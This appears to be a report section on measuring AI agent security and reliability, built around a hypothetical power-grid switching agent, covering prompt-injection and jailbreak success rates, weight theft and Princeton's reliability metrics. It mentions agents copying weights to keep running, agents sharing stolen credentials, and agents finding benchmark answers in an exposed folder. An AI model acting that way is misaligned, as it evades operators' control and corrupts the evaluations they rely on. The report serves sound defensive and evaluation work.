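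A limit on attempts can matter as much as the model's own resistance. Suppose the company detects one in five failed attacks on the agent and then blocks the sender. With a 1 per cent success rate per attempt, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

> 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2)

or about 5 per cent, instead of near certainty with unlimited attempts. But an attacker who can open 20 accounts is back to about 63 per cent. A useful security test therefore has to include the monitoring and the process for registering accounts, and a test of the model alone leaves both out.

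### What published attack rates show

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition in which people tried 1.8 million times to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Only roughly 3 per cent of attempts succeeded (more than 60,000), but every agent was broken at least once, and most agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

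Some developers now publish attack success rates for repeated attempts. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported prompt-injection tests with up to 200 attempts. In a coding environment, none succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without additional safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

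A buyer who saw only the coding result would think the model was immune. The figures also show that the attempts were not independent, because a 17.8 per cent success rate on a single attempt would otherwise have risen to 99 per cent after about 25 attempts. Some test scenarios apparently resisted repeated attacks. The grid company would need to know whether its control room resembles those scenarios or the ones that failed, and it would need new figures for any later model.

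A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same pattern in older research on evasion. Testing against a fixed list of known attacks measures how well the developer has prepared for those attacks.

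### Expert hours needed to defeat safeguards

AISI accounts for the attacker's effort by measuring how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI tests models before and after deployment, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and passes the results to developers so they can strengthen the safeguards.

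AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. AISI's specialists needed about 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours for the second's, a roughly fortyfold improvement, though 7 hours is still less than one working day. AISI also reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

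A single measurement of the time needed to find a jailbreak is weak statistical evidence. If this time varies like the wait for a random event, one success after 7 hours is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. A test that ends without a success gives only a lower bound on the average. By the 3/*n* rule, a team that finds nothing in 60 hours has shown that the average is at least 20 hours. A pass mark in expert hours would therefore need tests by several independent teams with an agreed level of skill.

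Expert hours also don't measure how far a successful attack spreads. Once someone has spent the 7 hours finding a jailbreak, anyone who gets a copy can use it with almost no work, so it also matters how quickly the developer learns of the jailbreak and blocks it.

Automation further weakens expert hours as a measure of resistance. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does the searching, an attack requires computing time and queries to the model, and many queries give the developer more chances to notice the attack. A measure of resistance would then have to include expert hours, computing time and queries.

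### Certified robustness

A developer can sometimes prove mathematically that a model's answer will stay the same for every change to the input within a stated limit. This guarantee, called certified robustness, rules out all evasion attacks within that limit, including ones that nobody has thought of and that testing could miss.

One method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose a model has to tell from a camera image whether a switch is open or closed. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. The guarantee covers every change smaller than

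> *R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*₂ is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With only two possible answers, *p*₂ is 1 − *p*₁ and the formula reduces to σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*₁). If σ is 0.5 and the model answers "open" on 99 per cent of noisy copies, *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

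This limit covers only small changes to an image. *R* is measured across the whole image, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, reaches the limit of 1.16. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which the certificate doesn't cover. A sticker on the switch could alter thousands of pixels, and Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have carried out evasion attacks with physical objects.

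Stronger noise raises σ but makes the image harder to classify. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' system was both correct and certified up to a distance of 0.5 for 49 per cent of images. The proof also depends on an estimate of *p*₁. If the model gives the same answer for 1,000 noisy copies, *p*₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, but this requires running the model 1,000 times for one decision. A certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

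Language has no equally useful measure of distance. "Do not open breaker four" and "Now open breaker four" are almost the same sentence, but a switching agent must treat them as opposites. A certificate could therefore cover the grid agent's camera or sensor readings, but not its response to a maintenance ticket.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys the available methods. Part 2, a 2023 standard, is about the use of formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. A developer can use it to prove that an answer holds over a range of inputs, but must choose the property and the range. Proofs for large networks also take a lot of computing power, a limitation that NIST's taxonomy mentions for formal methods in general. ISO and IEC have been working on a third part, about statistical methods.

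### Stealing a model's weights

If someone copies the grid agent's weights, they can study the model for weaknesses without the company noticing, then use what they find against the deployed agent. For a model that could help build weapons, theft is worse because the developer's monitoring, account bans and shutdown commands don't work on a stolen copy. Safeguards built into the weights may not last either. In October 2026, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models was effective, but that the effect didn't necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

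RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop at each.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
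| SL4 | Routine operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels specify the attacker's budget, which an attack success rate alone leaves out. But RAND doesn't put a number on "probably", and testing SL5 directly by hiring 1,000 people for several years isn't feasible. An assessor can instead check a developer's defences against the measures RAND recommends for a level. This is indirect evidence, like the use of the software techniques that IEC 61508 prescribes for each safety integrity level.

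Developers' public claims don't line up neatly with the five levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had activated its ASL-3 security standard against weight theft. The standard covers most non-state attackers, but excludes sophisticated insiders and states. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so the two are not the same despite the matching number. Anthropic's published evidence mainly described its controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data can leave its systems.

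Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses the RAND levels and recommends higher ones for more dangerous capabilities. Recommending a level doesn't show that Google has reached it. In August 2025 xAI stated that its security was sufficient against a motivated non-state attacker, but it named no RAND level, and outsiders could not have checked the claim from the statement alone.

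Some parts of weight security are easy to measure. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second. Copying the weights out would take about 11.6 days. If the developer detects the unusual traffic within a day, the thief has less than 9 per cent of the file. An independent tester could try to move a dummy file of the same size and record how much got out before anyone intervened. The result would cover only the routes tested, so a test of the network connection would not show whether someone with access to the machines could carry the weights out on a disk.

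An AI agent may also steal model weights. According to the National Law Review, the October 2026 practices for agent incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA single out copying model weights and running a model without monitoring as risks when agents try to keep themselves running. A developer that tests only against human intruders would miss theft by an agent.

Protecting the weights file doesn't fully protect the model. Vassilev and colleagues define model extraction as an attack that gains information about a model, and it may require only ordinary access to the model's answers. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, because success would weaken any scheme that depends on controlling access. A claim of SL3 or SL4 for the weights does not cover extraction or rebuilding.

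### Credentials and agent identity

In many early deployments, an agent uses a person's credentials. If the grid agent logs in as the engineer and opens a breaker, the control system records that the engineer opened it, and nobody can later tell which of them did. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's warning against this practice. NIST also warned against tokens that never change, overly broad access and excessive requests for human approval.

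In the July attack on Hugging Face, AI agents found working credentials for the platform and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, concluded that existing identity frameworks aren't equipped for agents. An agent can exist for seconds and run as thousands of copies. It can also become more capable after an upgrade while its permissions stay the same, which Kantara calls identity drift.

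NIST began its work on AI agent identity and authorization with a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten tenets in a blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), written by three NIST staff members and a colleague from the research organisation MITRE.

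Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should step in when the stakes are higher. The agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. The system should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

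Separating permission from decision matters most for prompt injection. The false maintenance ticket is an example of what security engineers call a confused deputy, where someone without authority tricks a program that has it. Under the tenets, a fixed rule outside the model would check whether the breaker belongs to the approved switching plan, and the result would be the same however persuasive the ticket was. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes several of the tenets at once.

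The value of minimal and temporary access can be estimated. Suppose the agent's token lasts 30 days and works on all 2,000 breakers in the region. A thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. If each token instead covers one five-minute sequence and its seven breakers, the thief can control only those seven breakers, for an average of two and a half minutes. Exposure, measured as breakers multiplied by time, falls by a factor of about 2.5 million, with no change to the model.

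Human approval is harder to get right. An engineer who approved every order would face 140 requests a day, with seven breakers in a sequence and 20 sequences a day. People who see that many tend to click "allow" without reading. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes an alternative NIST has pointed to, in which someone approves a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance. The grid engineer would then approve 20 plans a day, and the control system would reject any order outside them.

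Some of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password, and an OAuth extension called DPoP makes stolen tokens harder to use. SPIFFE gives each piece of software its own identity. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said at a 2026 conference that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of project.

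NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples. The guide would be a good place to define measurements, such as the maximum token lifetime, the time a revoked token can continue to authorise commands, and the share of logged actions that an auditor can trace to one agent. Without a limit on lifetime, a 30-day token and a five-minute token could both count as "temporary".

### What ETSI and NIST's control overlays require

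The European standards body ETSI adopted its general security standard for AI, EN 304 223, in December 2025. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles, from design to disposal, in 72 provisions. Of these, 49 are requirements, marked by the word "shall", and the rest are recommendations.

None of ETSI's 72 provisions sets a numerical pass mark. Developers and operators must ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI doesn't say how many attacks a system must face, who should carry them out or how often it may fail. Developers and operators must also limit permissions to what the system needs and protect confidential weights in a "proportionate" way. Operators choose their controls partly according to cost and their own tolerance for risk.

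The standard requires testing before deployment but does not require a particular result. It only recommends using independent testers and repeating the security tests after a major update. If half the planted tickets worked, the grid company would struggle to argue that its agent withstands attacks, but the standard does not specify what success rate would be too high.

A few provisions are specific enough to check directly. Developers must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and release cryptographic hashes for any model components they share. A hash is a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so the grid company can use it to confirm it received the genuine model. A matching hash doesn't show whether the model was trained on poisoned data.

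ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. Following it therefore doesn't create a legal presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity duties in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for those duties.

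NIST's August 2025 concept paper, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, to a particular use. Many controls leave a value for the organisation to set, such as how many failed logins lock an account, and an overlay can set that value.

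Such values are settings for a defence and don't measure how well it works. Locking an account after three failed logins is a precise requirement that an assessor can verify in a minute, but meeting it doesn't show how often attackers get in. The overlay approach, like ETSI's standard, prescribes practices, and the concept paper sets no minimum resistance to attack.

### Certificates that expire

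Many security specialists would object that a fixed pass mark is useless because attackers improve. A defence that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts in January may stop only half of them in June, even though the system is still certified. A published pass mark could even do harm if developers tune their systems to the test and do nothing more.

Experience with AI supports the first part of this objection. Adaptive attackers have broken defences that earlier tests rated nearly perfect, and AISI's automated method appeared within two months of its report on rising expert hours. But the objection is a stronger argument against permanent certificates than against pass marks. An organisation without a pass mark faces the same attackers but has no agreed point at which it must stop using the system.

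Cryptography has long used security thresholds with expiry dates. NIST's guidance accepts encryption with 112-bit strength until the end of 2030 and expects at least 128 bits after that. NIST can set dates that far ahead because mathematicians can estimate how many operations the best known attack needs. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a language model, so its security certificates would have to expire much sooner and be based on repeated test attacks.

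ETSI (2026) specifies automated, continuous conformity assessment in TS 104 008, arguing that one-time audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. Automated checks can quickly show that an update has made the grid agent vulnerable to a known attack. They are less likely to discover new kinds of attack, so people still have to look for those.

A time-limited requirement for the grid agent might read as follows, again with invented figures:

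> Two teams independent of the developer, each with 200 expert hours and full knowledge of the agent's defences, shall together submit 10,000 planted tickets to a simulated control room. The agent passes if none leads to an unauthorised breaker order. The certificate lapses after six months, after any change to the model, or as soon as the company learns of an attack that works on a similar agent.

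With no successes in 10,000 attempts, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.03 per cent per ticket, or about 3 per cent for an attacker with 100 tickets. If attackers doubled their success rate over the certificate's six months, the bound would rise to about 6 per cent. These figures are rough because the teams' attempts aren't independent and real attackers may be better. A larger test could allow a longer certificate, but no test size protects against a sudden discovery, so the requirement doesn't rely on the six-month limit alone.

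The main argument against this scheme is its cost. A supplier that updates its model every month would need a new certificate every month, which might discourage it from fixing security faults. A regulator could let an urgent repair go live while the tests run, provided the agent could only propose orders until it passed them.

### The four questions

Researchers can measure resistance to attack in several ways, but none of these documents sets a minimum level that a system must reach before use.

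| | Defined quantity? | Test procedure? | Pass mark? | Obligation before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | No: it defines kinds of attack | No | None; acceptable risk depends on the use | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Yes: whether a property holds over a range of inputs | Yes: formal methods | The user sets it | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| AISI's safeguard tests | Yes: expert hours to find a universal jailbreak | Yes: attacks by specialists | None | No; developers take part voluntarily |
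| RAND's security levels | Partly: the attacker's resources, but no probability of stopping the theft | No: recommended measures for each level | None | Only under a developer's own policy |
| NIST's agent identity tenets | No | Not yet; demonstrations are planned | None | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Partly: testing is compulsory, but the method is open | None | Only if a law or contract requires it |
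| NIST's control overlays | No: settings for controls | Partly: assessors check the controls | None in the concept paper | Not from the concept paper |

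## Consistent results and accurate confidence

An AI agent can complete a switching plan on one attempt and fail at the same plan on the next, even when nobody is attacking it. The grid company needs to know how much the agent's results vary and whether its stated confidence helps predict failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton University propose twelve metrics for this purpose. They released the first version in February 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published the final version later that year.

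### What average accuracy hides

Suppose two grid agents each complete 60 per cent of their test plans. Agent A always completes the same 60 plans out of 100 and always fails at the other 40. Agent B has a 60 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any plan. The company could give A the plans it always completes and leave the rest to the engineer. It could not do this with B, because B has a 40 per cent chance of failing even at a plan it has completed before.

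Running each task several times distinguishes the two agents. Researchers use pass@*k* for the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* for the probability that all of them do. For agent A, both are 60 per cent whatever the value of *k*. For agent B, with five attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent, and pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or 8 per cent. Pass@*k* suits work where someone can check several answers and keep the best one. Switching needs pass^*k*, because a later success doesn't undo a blackout caused by an earlier failure.

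If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* test runs, the usual estimate of pass^*k* is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, so its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. The paper interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

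Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how likely an agent is to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a single test of ten runs gives 2.2 per cent if eight runs succeed, 20 per cent if nine do and 100 per cent if all ten do. A useful estimate needs many more runs than the number of successes in a row.

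### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's repeated attempts at a task all end the same way. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, the score for that task is

> (2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. A task solved in 3 of 5 runs has *p* = 0.6 and scores 0.2², or 0.04.

| Successful runs out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
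|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

The formula changed between the first version of the paper and the final one. The old formula, which was still on Princeton's *Methodology* page in March 2026, overestimated the spread of the results, so every task without a unanimous outcome scored zero. The researchers replaced the formula after readers reported the mistake. A task solved in 4 of 5 runs now scores 0.36 instead of 0, so scores from the first version aren't comparable with current ones.

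The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because all five runs will agree by chance on a few tasks. With 50 runs, the average falls to 0.02. A standard that set a minimum for outcome consistency would therefore also have to specify the number of runs.

Two further metrics measure whether an agent takes the same types of action in the same proportions on each run, and whether it takes them in the same order. Suppose the grid agent measures, calculates, opens a breaker and confirms in one run, but calculates before measuring in the next. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, and each sequence has four steps, so the order scores 0.5. Order matters a great deal in switching because an agent can pass through a dangerous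 state before reaching the correct final one.

The last consistency metric measures how much an agent's use of resources, such as time, money and tool calls, varies across runs. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They average these ratios and convert the average, x, to a score between 0 and 1 with the function e⁻ˣ. An average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61.

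### Robustness

The three robustness metrics compare an agent's accuracy with and without a disturbance. If the grid agent completes 80 per cent of plans normally and 72 per cent when engineers word their requests differently, its prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.9. The score is capped at 1.

Fault robustness covers problems such as timeouts and server errors. Environment robustness covers harmless changes in format, such as a database that switches from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". To test prompt robustness, the researchers had a language model rewrite each task the way people type, with abbreviations and small mistakes. The testers chose all of these disturbances in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how a system would handle conditions that nobody anticipated.

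### Three measures of confidence

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. They then compare these ratings with the results in three ways.

Suppose the grid agent works through ten plans in a simulator. It reports 90 per cent confidence in five plans and completes four of them. It reports 60 per cent confidence in the other five and completes two.

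**Calibration** is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. The researchers sort tasks into groups by confidence and calculate

> Calibration error = Σ (*nᵢ*/*N*) × |*aᵢ* − *cᵢ*|

where *nᵢ* is the number of tasks in group *i*, *N* is the total number of tasks, *aᵢ* is the share of the group's tasks that the agent completed, and *cᵢ* is its average confidence. Here the first group is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, and each contains half the tasks, so the error is 0.15. The calibration score is 1 minus the error, or 0.85.

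**Discrimination** measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate

> Discrimination = (pairs in which the success has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The grid agent has six successes and four failures, which make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The agent is more confident in the success in 12 pairs and equally confident in both tasks in ten. Ties get half credit, so the score is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Guessing scores 0.5. Princeton's methodology page includes the half credit for ties, but the formula printed in the paper omits it, which would give an agent that always stated the same confidence a score of 0.

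The **Brier score** reflects both properties. If *cⱼ* is the agent's confidence on task *j*, and *yⱼ* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

> Brier score = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ (*cⱼ* − *yⱼ*)²

The original Brier score is the average squared error, but the researchers subtract it from 1 so that a higher score is better. In the example, the ten squared errors add up to 2.25, so the average is 0.225 and the score is 0.775.

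An agent can get a good Brier score even if it reports the same confidence for every answer. If the grid agent had reported 60 per cent on all ten plans, its calibration would have been perfect and its Brier score 0.76, almost as high as before, but its reports would no longer have helped anyone choose which plans to check. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and always reports 95 per cent confidence scores 0.95. The score therefore partly measures accuracy, even though the researchers intend their metrics to be independent of it.

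### What the grid company could do with calibrated confidence

Suppose the agent's confidence is accurate. On a typical day, the agent reports 99.9 per cent confidence for 15 of its 20 plans and 90 per cent for the other five. The company can expect 0.015 wrong plans among the 15 and 0.5 among the five, so the five contain 97 per cent of the expected errors. If the engineer reviews only those five and catches every mistake in them, about one wrong plan gets through every 67 days. If the confidence scores gave no information, reviewing five random plans would let a wrong plan through about every two and a half days.

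An agent with poor calibration but good discrimination would still be useful. The company couldn't tell how many errors to expect, but it could have the engineer check the five plans with the lowest confidence each day.

The calibration metric is too coarse for this kind of decision. It uses ten groups of equal width, so all scores from 90 to 100 per cent fall into the same group. Suppose an agent reports 99.9 per cent confidence on half its plans and 90.1 per cent on the other half, but succeeds 95 per cent of the time in both. Its average confidence in the group is also 95 per cent, so the measured calibration error is zero. But the plans reported at 99.9 per cent, which the engineer doesn't review, would fail 50 times as often as the agent's confidence implies. By the 3/*n* rule, checking the 99.9 per cent figure takes about 3,000 plans at that confidence level without an error, or 200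 days of live work at 15 plans a day.

It also matters when the agent is asked for its confidence, because a warning given after it opens the breakers is too late. The grid company would have to make the agent write a plan, rate it and wait before acting, and a score based on ratings given after the task might not apply to ratings given before it. The Princeton researchers chose self-assessment after the task because ordinary customers of commercial models can't see the model's internal probabilities, and other methods need extra training data or a second model.

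### Safety and the overall score

A language model reads the log of each task and looks for violations of set rules, such as a ban on destructive actions that the user didn't approve. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For the harm metric, the researchers take the worst violation in each violating task and give it a weight of 0.25 (low severity), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). They average these weights and subtract the result from 1. The two metrics together give

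> Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of the worst violation)

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, and predictability is the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and recommend treating it as a separate hard constraint, because the violations that matter most are rare. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would lose very little in an average.

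That reasoning also applies to the safety score. An agent that cuts off a hospital's power in one plan out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits four minor violations in 100 plans. The grid company would therefore need to see the number of violations at each severity level.

### Results for 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents handle airline customers' requests, such as refunds and booking changes. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

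Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes each agent's scores, averaged over both benchmarks.

| Metric | Lowest and highest of the 15 agents |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82 to 1.00 |
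| Prompt robustness | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Harm | 0.39 to 0.88 |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Most agents coped well with technical faults but varied much more in how they handled reworded instructions.

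Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, though agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers raised most models' accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random, so an operator would have gained almost nothing by using those models' confidence to choose which cases to review.

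The Brier scores show the same weakness. One agent on the tracker averaged 80 per cent accuracy and had a Brier score of 0.81. It would have scored at least 0.84 if it had always stated its average success rate on each benchmark as its confidence. GPT-5.5 did slightly better. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model, it had 79.5 per cent accuracy and a score of 0.84 on one benchmark, about what constant confidence would have given it. On the other, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for constant confidence.

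Newer models broke the rules less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. When agents broke a rule, the median harm score was 0.47, which corresponds to a worst violation of roughly medium severity.

The small number of tasks limits these comparisons. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of the same task from differences between tasks, because mixing them up can make noise look like progress. With 26 tasks and five runs each, the standard error of an 80 per cent accuracy is 3.5 percentage points if all 130 runs are independent. If the five runs of each task always agree, the standard error is 8 points, and a ten-point gain between models could be chance. Even 130 independent runs without a violation would only show that the violation rate is below about 2.3 per cent.

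The tests also had faults. Some agents found the answers to GAIA questions on public websites, and the test software had left the answers in a folder that agents could open. Princeton blocked access to both sources for the final version. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for models released that autumn, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra, for example, is more consistent than earlier models.

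### How well the metrics hold up

An agent that fails every task has perfect outcome consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker completed 16.7 per cent of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten agents that were more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy to distinguish agents like A and B. This is a good reason to measure consistency, but the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

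It also weakens the paper's main comparison. The same agent has an overall reliability of 0.69 and the best has 0.87, so nearly the whole range of accuracy corresponds to a narrow band of reliability scores. Part of the apparent lag comes from how the researchers built the scale. The individual metrics are better evidence, especially the finding that discrimination did not improve on GAIA.

Another objection is that capable models will eventually be reliable anyway, making separate metrics unnecessary. The researchers agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Agents A and B support their argument because they have the same accuracy but very different uses.

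Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is a poor one. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) give a mathematical reason. When a decision-maker must prepare for the worst case, choosing at random between several actions can be better than always taking the same one, much as a guard might vary a patrol route. The Princeton researchers reply that users can leave out or reinterpret any metric that doesn't suit their purpose.

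They call their weights subjective and weight each part of the score equally by default. This choice affects the ranking. The seventh-place agent on the tracker scores lower on consistency and predictability than the eighth-place agent, and ranks higher only because it is more robust. The average would hide the properties that the grid company needs to compare.

The safety scores depend on judgments by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers acknowledge that these judgments may be unreliable and plan to have people check them. GPT-4o's instructions define errors rated 6 to 8 out of 10, such as exposing personal data, as "high" severity, but the researchers then convert ratings up to 8 to "medium", which halves their weight.

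The metrics cover ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so a grid agent could score well on all twelve and still act on a false maintenance ticket. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists resistance to attack alongside the Princeton metrics, a sensible combination for high-stakes use.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores before deploying an agent beyond a trial, and that the minimums should rise with the agent's autonomy, but they do not specify any scores. Coding assistants are useful despite their mistakes because a programmer checks the result, but an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be unacceptable if it acts alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the idea of minimum scores, or "floors", and recommends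 setting them before testing begins. It also keeps the metrics separate instead of combining them into one score.

### Recoverability and governability

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 survey by Pan, Hong and Xie, describes recoverability in terms of the time needed to detect and repair a failure and how often the system can return to an earlier state without making things worse. The grid company could measure how long a breaker stays in the wrong position after a bad order. A hospital with backup batteries may get through a one-minute outage but not an hour-long one, and none of the twelve Princeton metrics distinguishes between the two.

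Governability is the extent to which people can audit and constrain a system's decisions over time. For example, if an engineer tells an agent to delete an outdated network map from its memory, the company should be able to show that the agent no longer uses the map or anything derived from it. The survey describes governability mostly through questions, so it is harder to measure than recoverability.

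Pan, Hong and Xie also count a correct answer based on unsound reasoning as a failure. An agent's confidence should therefore reflect both whether its answer is right and whether its reasoning is sound. This suits the grid, where a plan that works by luck may fail the next time. But someone has to judge the reasoning, and according to the survey, a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

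The larger gap is the lack of field data. Most of the studies in the survey are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults the researchers created. No public collection yet records agents' failures in real use along with the number of tasks, the software version and the conditions. Without these records, nobody can check whether an agent with a consistency of 0.87 in the laboratory fails less often in real use than one with 0.70.

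Neither the survey nor the Princeton paper reports that a standards body has adopted these metrics. Rabanser and colleagues list standard definitions and minimum thresholds for particular industries as future work. The survey uses NIST's risk management framework as guidance for organisations. It also cites NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which describes four stages for designing an evaluation and examining its results. A standards body could adopt the simpler formulas almost unchanged, but it would have to specify the tasks, the number of runs and the confidence groups before two laboratories could get comparable scores.

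### The four questions

These proposals define quantities and ways to test them more precisely than most standards do, but none of them is binding.

| | Defined quantity? | Test procedure? | Pass mark? | Obligation before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated-run success (pass^*k*) | Yes: probability that all *k* attempts succeed | Yes: run each task many times | None | No |
| The twelve Princeton metrics | Yes: a formula for each | Yes: repeated runs, disturbances and a language model as judge | None; organisations could set their own | No |
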